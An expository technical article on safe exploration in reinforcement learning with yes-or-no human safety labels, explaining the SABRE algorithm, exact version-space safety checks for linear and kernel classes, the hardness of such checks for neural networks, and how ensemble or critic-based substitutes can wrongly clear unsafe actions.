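# Judging action safety with ensembles and uniform confidence intervals when the learned safety function cannot be checked exactly

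## How can an agent know that an action is safe when safety is learned?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or computer program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is what its sensors report about the surroundings, and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An episode is one run of a policy for a fixed number of steps, H, called the horizon.

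An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it, which is a problem when some errors are dangerous. Research on safe exploration tries to avoid this. The simplest methods give the agent the exact safety rule in advance, but *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that in practice the full rule may not be available. The agent can instead learn the rule from actions that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It will keep encountering unlabeled actions, but it can still be sure about those that every rule consistent with the existing labels classifies the same way.

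Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2023), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, turn this idea into an algorithm called SABRE, for "safe binary-feedback reinforcement learning". Their running example is a robot vacuum that is rewarded for how much it cleans in a given time, but should not roll off a staircase, drive over electrical cords or suck up the owner's belongings. These hazards are hard to define in terms of raw sensor readings, but the owner can look at a situation and judge whether a given move would be safe. Bennett and colleagues want the robot to avoid every unsafe action, even during training, while it learns from these yes-or-no judgments. It should need few judgments and request them only between episodes, so that nobody has to watch it constantly. Earlier methods each missed some of these requirements, because some assumed a known safety rule and others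 needed numerical safety measurements or a person supervising in real time.

### Labels, candidate functions and disagreement

The safety function, written f⋆, takes a state s and an action a and returns +1 if the action is safe in that state and −1 if it is not. The agent does not know f⋆. It has a set D of labels, each a triple (s, a, c) in which c is the value of f⋆(s, a). These labels alone don't determine whether unlabelled actions are safe, so the designer also chooses a function class F, the set of candidate safety functions the learner can choose from. One common choice is the set of all linear classifiers on a given set of measured quantities, called features. Each classifier adds up the features using its own weights and classifies the action as safe if the total is not negative.

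Every label eliminates the candidates that contradict it. The survivors form the version space:

V(D) = { f ∈ F : f(s, a) = c for every (s, a, c) in D }

For each action a, the region of disagreement contains the states in which the survivors still conflict:

RDᵃ(D) = { s : there are f and f′ in V(D) with f(s, a) ≠ f′(s, a) }

The exact check tests whether every function in the version space classifies an action as safe. A check clears an action when it labels the action safe to take, and the action is wrongly cleared if it is actually unsafe.

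Suppose the robot can cross a hallway at any speed from 0 to 10, and speeds are safe up to some unknown threshold and unsafe above it. (SABRE's theory assumes a finite list of actions, so a real robot would pick from a fine grid of speeds.) The function class holds one function for each possible threshold t, with value +1 at speeds up to t and −1 above it. The owner has labelled speed 3 safe, which eliminates thresholds below 3, and speed 8 unsafe, which eliminates thresholds of 8 or more. The version space is therefore the set of thresholds with 3 ≤ t < 8. Under the exact check, all speeds from 0 to 3 count as safe, although the owner labelled only one of them, and speeds from 8 to 10 count as unsafe. Speeds strictly between 3 and 8 lie in the region of disagreement. For example, speed 5 is unsafe if the threshold is 4 and safe if it is 6.

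One more label can halve that region. If the owner judges speed 5.5 to be safe, the robot may use any speed up to 5.5, and only the speeds between 5.5 and 8 remain in dispute. Each further label at the midpoint halves the region again, so six labels reduce its width from 5 to less than 0.1. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) uses threshold functions as the classic case in which choosing the questions reduces the number of labels needed, because a binary search recovers the labels of m examples with about log₂ m requests. The robot can ask about speed 5.5 without driving at it, since SABRE requires only that the agent has already observed the state. The owner can then judge any action in that state, including actions the robot has never taken.

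Requesting labels only inside the region of disagreement is an idea from active learning, the study of algorithms that choose which examples a person should label. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed it in 1994. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, explains it with points on a plane that an unknown straight line divides into plus and minus. If every line that separates the labelled points puts a new point on the minus side, the learner can deduce its label without asking. A false deduction in ordinary active learning makes a classifier less accurate, but in SABRE it can lead the robot to take an unsafe action.

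The deduction is sound only if the true safety function belongs to the function class, an assumption called realizability. Correct labels then never eliminate the true function from the version space, so any action that every function in the version space classifies as safe is safe. If the assumption is false, the check can approve unsafe actions. Suppose the robot's brush catches on a rug at speeds near 1. No threshold function can represent a hazard at low speed. After speed 3 is labeled safe, the exact check therefore classifies speed 1 as safe too. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on this assumption a major limitation of their work.

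The labels must also be correct. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) explains that when labels are noisy, or the function class does not contain the true function, one conflicting label is not enough to rule out a candidate. A learner that discards candidates quickly may permanently lose the best one, so algorithms for this setting keep candidates whose error rates are slightly above the lowest.

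SABRE also needs a fallback policy that its designers know in advance is safe. Without one, an agent with few labels could reach a state where it can't confirm that any action is safe. For the vacuum robot, staying put may be enough. In other applications, the fallback could end the episode early or hand control to an expert. *Learning When Not to Learn* describes a growing body of theory that also assumes a safe fallback action.

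### SABRE step by step

A simpler method than SABRE would be just as safe. The agent could pursue its ordinary reward, switch to the fallback policy whenever it reaches a state with disputed actions, and request labels there. But this method does not steer the agent toward informative states, so Bennett and colleagues could not prove how fast the disagreement shrinks. They also could not bound the number of labels, because the mix of states the agent meets shifts as its policy changes.

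SABRE separates learning about safety from earning reward:

1. From the labels so far, it computes the set Π(D) of policies that are safe according to every function in the version space. The fallback policy always belongs to this set. A designer can enforce the restriction with a layer of software between agent and environment that examines each proposed action and substitutes the fallback's action if the exact check does not clear it.
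2. It replaces the real reward with an artificial one: 1 in any state where the safety of at least one action is in dispute, 0 elsewhere. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which SABRE treats as a black box, then looks for the permitted policy that reaches such states most often.
3. The agent runs this policy for a batch of episodes and records the states it meets. Afterwards it requests labels for the actions in those states that are still in dispute.
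4. SABRE repeats the search and the labelling several times with the same set of permitted policies. It then recomputes the set, which the new labels have usually enlarged, and starts another round, called an epoch.
5. After the last epoch it restores the real reward, and the black-box algorithm optimizes that over the policies that are now known to be safe.

In the house, the artificial reward would lead the robot to places such as the landing at the top of the stairs, provided it can get there using only moves cleared as safe. There it would record the view without rolling forward, and the owner would later mark "forward" as unsafe.

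The number of epochs equals the horizon H because the proof handles one time step per epoch. Every policy starts from the same distribution of first states, so one epoch is enough to resolve nearly all disagreement about the first action. The permitted policies can then take nearly any safe first action and reach the second states that safe policies can reach, so the next epoch does the same for the second action. After h epochs the agent knows which of the first h actions are safe, up to a small remaining chance of disagreement. Bennett and colleagues suspect that a better analysis could remove the need for separate epochs.

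### Safety is certain, good performance is probable

If realizability holds, the labels are correct and the agent has a safe fallback, SABRE takes no unsafe action during training and returns a safe policy. This holds with certainty, because Π(D) contains only safe policies whatever labels the agent has collected. In an unlucky run, the region of disagreement stays larger, so the agent has fewer permitted actions and earns less reward.

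How much less depends on how often the agent would run into disagreement. Let U(D) be the largest probability, over all policies that are truly safe, of meeting at least one state during an episode in which some action is in dispute. Write SubOpt(π; Π′) for the shortfall of a policy π: the expected total reward of the best policy in a set Π′ minus that of π. For any policy π in Π(D), Bennett and colleagues prove that

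SubOpt(π; all safe policies) ≤ SubOpt(π; Π(D)) + H · U(D)

The proof compares the best safe policy with a cautious copy of it. The copy takes the same actions until it reaches a state with a disputed action, where it takes the fallback's action instead. The two behave identically in episodes without disagreement, and in any other episode the copy loses at most H, since each of the H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1. Its expected loss is therefore at most H times the chance of reaching disagreement. The copy is itself a permitted policy, so the best permitted policy does at least as well. With a horizon of 20 steps and a 1% chance of disagreement, the best permitted policy's expected reward is at most 0.2 below the best safe policy's, out of a possible total of 20.

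The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SABRE's final policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most ε, where the designer chooses both ε and δ. Half of ε covers the loss from the remaining disagreement, and half covers imperfect optimization at the end. The guarantee is only probable because the black-box algorithm may by chance fail to find a good policy, or a batch of episodes may miss disputed states that matter.

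The theorem comes with a bound on the number of labels, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ too. Leaving out minor logarithmic factors, it is

A · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · H² · d_Π · d_θ² · d_VC

Here A is the number of actions. The VC dimension d_VC measures how flexible the function class is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, and for thresholds it is one. The policy-cover dimension d_Π reflects the complexity of the environment. It is the number of policies needed to visit, together, any set of states at least as often as any single permitted policy does, and it never exceeds the number of states when that number is finite. The required number of episodes grows much faster than the number of labels, at least in proportion to H⁴/ε. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies that term by 100 but only triples the factor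 log(1/ε) in the label bound. This suits a household robot, which can easily drive more episodes by itself but needs its owner's attention for labels.

The remaining factor, d_θ, is an upper limit on the disagreement coefficient. This coefficient is defined using the functions that differ from the true one on at most a share r of situations. It is the share of situations on which at least two of these functions conflict, divided by r, at the r that makes this ratio largest. In the speed example, with speeds drawn uniformly, these functions are thresholds within a band that covers at most a share r of speeds on either side of the true threshold. They conflict on at most a share 2r of speeds, so the coefficient is 2. When the coefficient is small, candidates close to the truth conflict on few situations, and labels shrink the region quickly.

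The disagreement coefficient can be far larger. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a case with the true function and n alternatives, each wrong on a different 1/n of the situations. Together the alternatives disagree with the true function on every situation, so the coefficient is n and the learner has to label n points. A house with n rooms, any one of which might contain a hazard, would be like this, because labelling the kitchen reveals nothing about the bedroom. Hanneke's 2014 survey gives a worse case. Suppose the positive cases fill an unknown rectangle in the plane, and every label so far is negative. Any unlabelled point lies in a tiny rectangle that fits all the labels, so the region of disagreement covers everything except the labelled points, and each further negative label removes only one point. SABRE's theorem excludes such problems by assuming a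 finite d_θ or a weaker technical condition. SABRE's safety needs neither condition, but in Hanneke's example the agent would stay with its fallback policy and learn nothing useful.

Methods that make weaker assumptions guarantee safety with high probability rather than with certainty. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies a learner that must obey an unknown safety constraint in every round. The learner estimates the constraint by regression and satisfies it in each round with high probability. The method in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses noisy yes-or-no judgments from people and, much as SABRE does, starts from a policy known to be safe. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the method runs during training stays within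 its safety limits. Those limits apply to a policy's expected total over a whole run, whereas SABRE's rule covers every action.

### Why yes-or-no labels leave more in doubt

Much earlier work on learned safety assumed numerical feedback, such as a measured distance from danger. Bennett and colleagues compare this with binary labels in two plots of a linear safety function over a one-dimensional state. In the first plot, the labels form a cluster of safe points and a cluster of unsafe points, and any state in the gap between them could be safe or unsafe. The second plot shows numerical values, with positive values meaning safe. A straight line through these values crosses zero at a fairly definite place, so only a narrow band around the crossing remains uncertain. The binary labels leave far more uncertainty, even though only the numerical data contain noise.

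In the hallway, suppose the owner could measure a safety margin instead of answering yes or no. The margin falls in a straight line as speed rises, and it is +4 at speed 1 and +2 at speed 3. The line reaches zero at speed 5, so two measurements at safe speeds locate the threshold exactly. Two "safe" labels at the same speeds would not determine which speeds above 3 are safe. Binary labels do not extend to untested cases in this way, so an agent that relies on them has to work out precisely which safety functions remain possible.

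### When the exact check is out of reach

Everything so far assumes that a computer can carry out the exact check. The version space usually contains infinitely many functions, so a computer cannot go through them one by one. Bennett and colleagues instead write each candidate as the sign of a numerical function g(s, a) and find the lowest and highest values that g(s, a) can take among all functions that fit the labels. If both values are at least zero, the action is safe. If both are negative, it is unsafe, and otherwise it is in dispute. In the hallway example, g is the threshold minus the speed. At speed 2 the lowest possible value is 1, so that speed is safe. At speed 5 the values run from −2 to nearly 3, so that speed is in dispute. For linear classes and some kernel classes (a more flexible family), finding the two extremes is a linear or quadratic program, which standard software can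 solve.

No comparably tractable method is available for neural networks and other generic models. In Appendix A.3 of their paper, Bennett and colleagues suggest two computable substitutes for the exact check. The first is to fit a model to the labels with a method that permits uniform confidence intervals, and to treat the values inside the interval around each prediction as the possible safety values. "Uniform" means that, with high probability, all the intervals contain the true values simultaneously, which matters when an agent consults thousands of them. The second is to train an ensemble, which is several models fitted to the same task, and to treat the range of their predictions as the range of possible values.

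Bennett and colleagues describe the proposal in a few sentences of an appendix, then warn that such methods could depart from the theory and "therefore our safety guarantees may no longer hold". They add that the substitutes may be practical and perform well, and that safety may still mostly hold if they are reasonably accurate. They do not say how accurate the substitutes must be, and their own experiment used the exact check with a linear class.

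In the hallway example, an ensemble can clear an unsafe speed. Suppose it consists of three models with thresholds at 4, 5 and 7. All three fit both of the owner's labels and classify speed 3.5 as safe, so the ensemble clears it. A threshold of 3.2 fits the labels equally well, so the exact check would have left 3.5 in dispute. If 3.2 is the true threshold, the ensemble was wrong to clear 3.5.

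## Which function classes can be checked exactly?

The exact check clears an action if the version space contains no dissenting function, meaning a function that fits every label and yet classifies the action as unsafe. In the formulation of Bennett and colleagues, where each candidate is the sign of a numerical function g, the search for one becomes a minimization. Any function class can be written this way, because a function with values +1 and −1 is already numerical. Let G be the set of numerical functions. For labels (s₁, a₁, c₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ, cₙ), the problem is

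minimize g(s, a) over all g in G, subject to cᵢ · g(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, n

The product cᵢ · g(sᵢ, aᵢ) is non-negative when g agrees with the label. If the minimum is at least zero, no candidate classifies the action as unsafe, so the action is safe. The maximum under the same constraints matters only for choosing labels, since it separates disputed actions from those that every candidate classifies as unsafe. Whether a computer can find the minimum depends on G.

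### Linear classes

Suppose a function φ turns each state and action into d features, and a candidate's value is the weighted sum w · φ(s, a), with every weight between −1 and 1. These limits exclude no safety function, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any value. Without the limits, the minimum could be minus infinity. Each of the n labels adds one linear constraint, and the upper and lower limits on each weight add two more. The result is a linear program with d variables and n + 2d constraints.

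A case with two features is small enough to solve by hand. Let x₁ be the vacuum robot's distance from the stairs and x₂ its speed, so that a candidate classifies a move as safe if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ 0. The owner has labelled distance 3 with speed 1 safe, and distance 1 with speed 2 unsafe. The constraints are

3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 0
−1 ≤ w₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ w₂ ≤ 1

That makes six constraints, or 2 + 2 · 2. The weights that satisfy them fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (1, −1/2), (1, −1) and (1/3, −1). A linear function takes its lowest and highest values over such a region at corners, so four evaluations settle each action:

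| Distance, speed | (0, 0) | (1, −1/2) | (1, −1) | (1/3, −1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 1/3 | safe |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −1/3 | in dispute |
| 1, 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −8/3 | unsafe |

Every candidate function classifies distance 4 with speed 1 as safe, even though the owner never labelled it. The candidates disagree about distance 2 with speed 1. The function with weights (1/3, −1) classifies it as unsafe because it requires a distance of at least three times the speed, and this stricter rule is consistent with both labels.

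All-zero weights satisfy the constraints whatever the labels are, so the minimum in a linear class is never above zero. A safe action is one whose minimum is exactly zero. Rounding errors can make software return a tiny negative number instead, so even with a linear class the designer has to decide how small a number to ignore.

The value at distance 4 and speed 1 always equals 1.4 times the value at the safe label minus 0.2 times the value at the unsafe label. The safe label's value cannot be negative and the unsafe label's value cannot be positive, so the total is never negative. These multipliers solve the dual of the linear program and prove the action safe without further search. Bennett and colleagues suggest storing dual solutions from earlier checks and trying them on new actions first, which may avoid solving a new program. They also suggest discarding labels that the others already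 imply.

### SABRE's experiment with a linear class

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE with a linear class in a small simulated environment with a horizon of 5, four actions and 21 hidden states. The agent receives safety features for each action and a noisy observation of the hidden state. Unsafe actions lead to an unsafe path, and the fallback action leads to a safe path that gives no reward. Of the two other paths, one gives high reward but reveals the safety features slowly, and the other loses reward but reveals them quickly. An agent therefore does better if it learns about safety before it pursues reward.

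Bennett and colleagues repeated the 7,000-episode experiment five times. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, as the black-box algorithm. SABRE spent the first 5,500 episodes exploring safety, in five epochs that each had 1,000 episodes of training and 100 of collecting states. It then optimized reward for 1,000 episodes and ran the final policy for 500. It took no unsafe action in any run, requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, and finished close to the best possible return of 2.8. Ordinary PPO, which optimized reward for all 7,000 episodes with no safety check, reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions.

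SABRE had a modest advantage over the simpler method, which labels disputed actions only as they turn up. SABRE needed fewer rounds of labelling, and its best configuration reached a return of 1.9 with only about 70 labels. But Bennett and colleagues describe the simpler method as a strong baseline that was almost as competitive. Their October 2022 preprint lacks both this comparison and the appendix on safety checks and their substitutes.

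The agent took no unsafe actions, as the theory predicts when the safety function is linear in the given features. The simulation was built to meet that condition, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the function class is wrong. It does show that an agent can keep the guarantee while using neural networks elsewhere, since the policy was a two-layer network and only the safety functions had to be linear.

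### Kernel classes need a margin

A linear class works well only if its features suit the problem. Kernel classes are more flexible. A kernel K measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and each candidate g is a weighted sum of similarities to various pairs. The RKHS norm ‖g‖ measures how irregular g is relative to the kernel.

Some kernels are too flexible for the exact check. The Gaussian kernel is universal, so its functions can fit any labelling of a finite set of distinct points. For any unlabelled action, some functions that fit all the existing labels classify it as safe and others classify it as unsafe. The check therefore clears only actions that the owner has already labelled safe.

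A limit on the norm does not help by itself. Dividing g by 1,000 also divides its norm by 1,000, but leaves every sign the same, so any labelling that was possible without the limit is still possible. Bennett and colleagues therefore add a margin. They assume that some function g⋆ has the correct signs, satisfies |g⋆(s, a)| ≥ 1 for every state and action, and has a norm of at most M. The constraints become

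cᵢ · g(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ 1 for every label, and ‖g‖ ≤ M

Shrinking g now breaks the margin, and enlarging it breaks the norm bound. By the representer theorem, the best g is a weighted sum of similarities to the labelled pairs and the pair under test, so the search over infinitely many functions reduces to a search over finitely many weights. If β is the list of weights and L the table of similarities between those pairs, then ‖g‖² = βᵀLβ. The objective and the margin constraints are linear in β and the norm bound is quadratic, so the check is a quadratically constrained linear program. It takes longer to solve than a linear program but is still convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one.

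The bound M determines how far each label reaches. Suppose there is a single label, "safe", and a second action has similarity k to the labelled one, on a scale where each action has similarity 1 to itself. The lowest possible value at the second action is then

k − √((1 − k²)(M² − 1))

This is at least zero when k ≥ √(1 − 1/M²). With M = 2, one safe label is enough to clear every action whose similarity to the labeled action is about 0.87 or more, but with M = 10 the similarity must be at least 0.995. For a Gaussian kernel, raising M from 2 to 10 shrinks the cleared distance from about 0.54 to 0.10 length scales.

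The margin also restricts the problem. Functions built from a Gaussian kernel are continuous, so they cannot jump from +1 to −1 between neighboring points. A gap containing no state-action pairs must therefore separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. If the robot in the hallway can choose any speed, there is no gap at the threshold. A grid of permitted speeds creates one, but a finer grid requires a larger M. We cannot confirm from labels that M is large enough, and Gaussian-process confidence intervals often depend on a similar bound.

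### Why neural networks resist an exact check

In a neural network, the weights of one layer act on the previous layer's output, so g is not linear in the weights. The weights that fit the labels therefore may not form a convex set. Methods that improve the weights step by step can stop at a point where no small change helps, even though a much lower value exists elsewhere.

A better algorithm is unlikely to solve this in general. Searching for a dissenting network means adding the disputed action to the data with the label "unsafe" and checking whether any network in the class fits all n + 1 labels. Conversely, a fast exact check would give a fast way to decide whether any network in the class can fit a set of labels: add the labels one at a time and check whether the version space still permits the next one. The exact check is therefore hard for every class of networks for which this training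 problem is hard.

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proves that the question is hard even for a network with two hidden nodes and one output node, each of which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Blum and Rivest explain that exact solutions to NP-complete problems are usually feasible only for small instances.

Blum and Rivest's proof uses the NP-complete problem of dividing a set of elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely into one group. They turn each element into a negative example, and each subset into a positive example at the sum of its elements' points. Each of the two hidden nodes corresponds to a plane that cuts off some of the negative examples, and the two planes define the two groups. If a subset fell entirely into one group, that group's plane would also cut off the subset's positive example. A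 few extra examples rule out other solutions, so the network can fit the data if and only if the original problem has a solution.

Modern networks mostly use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs is NP-hard even with two inputs and a target error of zero. The running time of the best exact algorithm they cite grows as 2ᵏ · nᵈᵏ for k hidden units, n data points and d inputs. With 100 points, two inputs and five hidden units, that factor is about 3 × 10²¹. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that training somewhat more complicated networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem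 that probably lies outside NP. These ReLU results concern fitting numerical values, so Blum and Rivest's theorem applies more directly to yes-or-no safety labels.

This hardness is a worst-case result, and it disappears when the network is large enough. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives an efficient randomized algorithm for training networks with as many ReLUs as data points. But Froese and Hertrich note that networks of that size can fit any values. After 300 labels, for example, networks with 301 hidden units can fit either label at any new action, so every unlabelled action is in dispute. An exact check may therefore be infeasible for small networks, and it is useless for large ones because its answer is known in advance.

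Replacing a large network with the smallest one that computes the same function, to make it easier to check, is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the minimum number of hidden neurons is NP-hard for two-hidden-layer ReLU networks, even with a single input.

### The direction of the error

When the exact minimum is out of reach, a designer can approximate it from above or from below:

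minimum over a larger class ≤ true minimum ≤ value of any function found by a search

A search that fits networks to the labels approximates the minimum from above. If it finds a network that fits all the labels and gives the action a negative value, the action is certainly in dispute. If it finds none, such a network may still exist.

An outer relaxation approximates the minimum from below by replacing the function class with a larger one that a computer can search completely. If the larger class contains no dissenting function, neither does the original, and the action is safe as long as realizability holds. If the larger class does contain one, that function may be outside the original class, in which case the agent avoids the action unnecessarily.

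The three-model ensemble in the hallway example overestimates the minimum. At speed 3.5 its lowest value is 0.5, but the true minimum is −0.5. A relaxation that allows thresholds down to 2.5, even though the labels rule out any below 3, underestimates the minimum. At speed 2.8 it gives −0.3, but the true minimum is 0.2. An underestimate means that the agent gets less reward or the owner has to provide an extra label, but it causes no accident.

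Blum and Rivest's results can be used to build such a relaxation, although their paper is not about safety. They consider a variant of their three-node network that outputs +1 when exactly one hidden node is active, and show that training it is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. They also show that a linear classifier can fit any examples this network can fit, provided its features include the original inputs and all products of two inputs. So if a dissenting network exists, a dissenting linear classifier does too, and a linear program will find it. However, the number of features grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the larger class of functions leaves more actions in dispute.

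The kernel program above is also a relaxation. It imposes the margin only at labelled pairs, whereas the assumption requires it everywhere, so it allows some functions that the assumption excludes.

### Linear checks on learned features

Bennett and colleagues suggest a compromise between linear classes and neural networks. The designer trains a network to classify the labelled actions, keeps its learned features φ̂, and runs the linear program on them. The check is then exact for linear classifiers on φ̂, but the true safety function may not be one of them. Training favors features that separate the existing labels and may discard information about hazards that the labels don't cover. If φ̂ gives a bare floor and a floor with a thin cable the same features, every linear classifier on φ̂ will give them the same label. Retraining the features after each batch of labels also changes the function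 class, so an action can lose its clearance even if no label contradicts it.

A more cautious version allows for errors in the features. Its candidates have the form w · (φ̂(s, a) + e(s, a)), where the error e is at most ε in size. Bennett and colleagues show that the check reduces to quadratically constrained linear programs if the designer models e with a kernel. They also mention modelling e with a neural network and using Lagrangian methods, which turn constraints into penalties, but this brings back the non-convex search. The designer must also choose an ε large enough for the class to contain the true safety function, but not so large that nearly everything is in dispute.

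Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, offer some evidence on how well linear functions of learned features cover the truth. Their problem is to bound the error of an image classifier h on unlabelled images from a new source. They search for a critic h′, a linear classifier on the network's frozen features, that agrees with h on familiar data but disagrees with it on the new data. The quantity they try to maximize is the disagreement discrepancy:

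Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on the new data − disagreement on the familiar data

If the true labels produce no larger discrepancy than the critic does, the error of h on the new data is at most its error on the familiar data plus Δ(h, h′), apart from a correction for sample size. This assumption plays a role similar to that of realizability.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. It held in every case with critics that used the full features, and in 98.9% of cases with critics that used only the classifier's final scores, one per class. The second figure dropped to 75% for networks deliberately trained to make familiar and new images hard to tell apart, because such training removes the differences that critics use. The full features gave a looser bound, however. For ordinarily trained networks, it missed the true error by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 15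 for the final scores. All these figures concern average error over a dataset, so a valid bound does not rule out a wrong answer about a particular action.

### Searching for a dissenting network

A designer who wants to keep the full flexibility of a network can test an action by adding it to the data with the label "unsafe" and retraining, to see whether a network can fit both the data and that label. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni used this kind of constrained refitting in active learning, and El-Yaniv and Wiener used it for classifiers that can abstain. When labels are noisy, the test compares how well the data can be fitted under each of the two possible labels for the action. A failed refit doesn't prove that no such network exists, because training may have missed it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every state-action pair in doubt needs its own training run, and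 SABRE's small experiment involved up to 140,000 pairs (7,000 episodes of five steps with four actions each).

Training one critic against a whole batch of actions takes much less computation. With two classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement loss is the logistic loss with the label flipped, so standard training software can minimize it. But a single critic cannot express every possible disagreement with the model. Suppose the current model in the hallway has its threshold at 5, so it classifies speed 3.5 as safe and 7.5 as unsafe. A threshold of 3.2 disagrees with it at 3.5, and a threshold of 7.8 disagrees with it at 7.5, but no threshold does both. So even if a critic trained on a batch agrees with the model about one action, another function that fits the labels may still disagree.

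Flexible critics also have the opposite problem, since they can disagree almost anywhere. Detectron, the method of *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains critics to match the known labels while contradicting a deployed model on new data. It raises an alarm only if they disagree with the model significantly more often than they would on familiar data. This baseline makes disagreement informative even for flexible networks, but the test applies to a batch of data and does not establish that individual actions are safe.

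In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, the losses Rosenfeld and Garg and Detectron use to search for the largest disagreement can miss it even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. They designed a loss without this flaw and compared it with Rosenfeld and Garg's on 130 combinations of dataset shift and model. The new loss found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them, so the earlier searches had often missed the largest one. Marchant and colleagues point out that such a miss makes the error bound look tighter than it should and may make it invalid. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported that their bound failed no more often than its stated probability, but in Marchant and colleagues' replication, the bounds from both losses failed more often than stated when that probability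 was small.

Marchant and colleagues show that with only two classes, such as safe and unsafe, all three losses are equivalent and none has the flaw. This result assumes unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function. So a search for a dissenting safety function can still fail if training stops too early or the critics are too simple, and a better loss function would not fix either problem.

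## What must a substitute check get right?

Bennett and colleagues do not say what a substitute check needs to keep SABRE's guarantees, but four conditions can be inferred from their algorithm and proof. The substitute must clear no unsafe action that the agent could take, and it must clear enough actions for learning to progress. Anything it rules out must stay ruled out as labels accumulate. Its answers must remain valid even when the agent's own decisions determine which data it sees.

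### Where SABRE relies on the check

SABRE uses the check to limit the agent to cleared actions, to set the artificial reward for exploration, and to choose which actions the owner labels.

The agent's safety depends on limiting it to cleared actions, so a substitute check guarantees safety only if every action it clears is safe in every state the agent could reach. These states include many that the agent never visits, because the black-box algorithm may try any permitted policy during its search. A single mistake can also make new states reachable. If the check wrongly clears a move over the top stair, the robot lands on the floor below, where no safe policy would have taken it and where the check must be applied in unfamiliar surroundings.

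A check that clears only the fallback policy's actions is perfectly sound, but the robot then never cleans anything. This is why the second condition matters. SABRE's bound on lost reward carries over to a substitute if Û(D) replaces U(D). Let Û(D) be the largest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting a state where the substitute leaves some action in dispute or wrongly classifies a safe action as unsafe. The cautious copy of the best safe policy now takes the fallback's action in those states. In all other states the substitute clears whatever the best policy does, so the copy is a permitted policy and

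SubOpt(π; all safe policies) ≤ SubOpt(π; cleared policies) + H · Û(D)

The loss becomes small only if Û(D) falls as labels come in. A small disagreement coefficient ensures this for the exact check, but a substitute needs a separate argument that Û(D) will fall. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses confidence intervals around numerical safety measurements, and requires those intervals to contain the true value in all states at all times and to shrink fast enough.

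On some problems, no safe algorithm can bring its average loss down to zero, whatever check it uses. Sridharan and Yoo define a measure of how much pursuing reward conflicts with learning about the constraint, and they prove this result for problems where the measure's long-run average stays large. But their learner receives feedback only on the actions it takes. SABRE is better placed because the owner can also judge actions the agent has never tried.

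### A false "safe" may never be corrected

If the check reports a safe action as disputed, the owner has to provide an extra label, and the agent has to do without the action until then. Both effects are limited. In SABRE's experiment, marking every action as disputed would have required at most 7,500 labels (500 episodes of collecting states, with five steps each and three actions besides the fallback), compared with about 280 for the exact check. Each percentage point that excess caution adds to Û(D) raises the bound on lost reward by 1% of the largest possible total reward.

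Classifying a safe action as unsafe is a worse error in the long run, because SABRE requests labels only for disputed actions and so the owner never gets a chance to correct it. The error doesn't hurt anyone, but the robot might avoid a harmless hallway forever.

An unsafe action that the check reports as safe also goes unlabelled, and the agent may take it. Taking it doesn't reveal the error, because SABRE learns about safety only from the owner's labels and the owner isn't watching. The robot could therefore drive over the same cable in every episode.

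*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) gives an example of how this happens with a neural network trained to learn a region made of two separate triangles. A simple method treated outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain and requested labels only there. In one run, the initial random sample contained no positive examples from the second triangle. After ten rounds of label requests, the method was still concentrating on the first triangle and missing the second. Cohn and colleagues explain that training tends to draw sharp boundaries and make a network "overly confident" in unknown regions. If the triangles had marked unsafe actions, the network would have classified the whole second triangle as safe, and the method would never have requested labels there.

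More labels do not necessarily reduce a learner's error. *Two faces of active learning* describes data in four groups along a line, with 90% of the points in the two outer groups. The learner repeatedly fits one threshold and asks for the label of the point nearest to it. The first threshold falls in one of the small middle groups, and every later query comes from that group. The learner never asks about the other middle group and labels all of it wrongly. Its error stays at 5% even with infinitely many labels, although another threshold would have an error of 2.5%. Dasgupta explains that a learner that keeps every plausible threshold avoids this, because some of those thresholds disagree about the neglected group. A substitute check loses this protection if its models agree where the full version space does not.

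One remedy is to have the owner label a random sample of cleared actions too, which would also help estimate the check's error rate. SABRE does not do this because the exact check makes no such errors.

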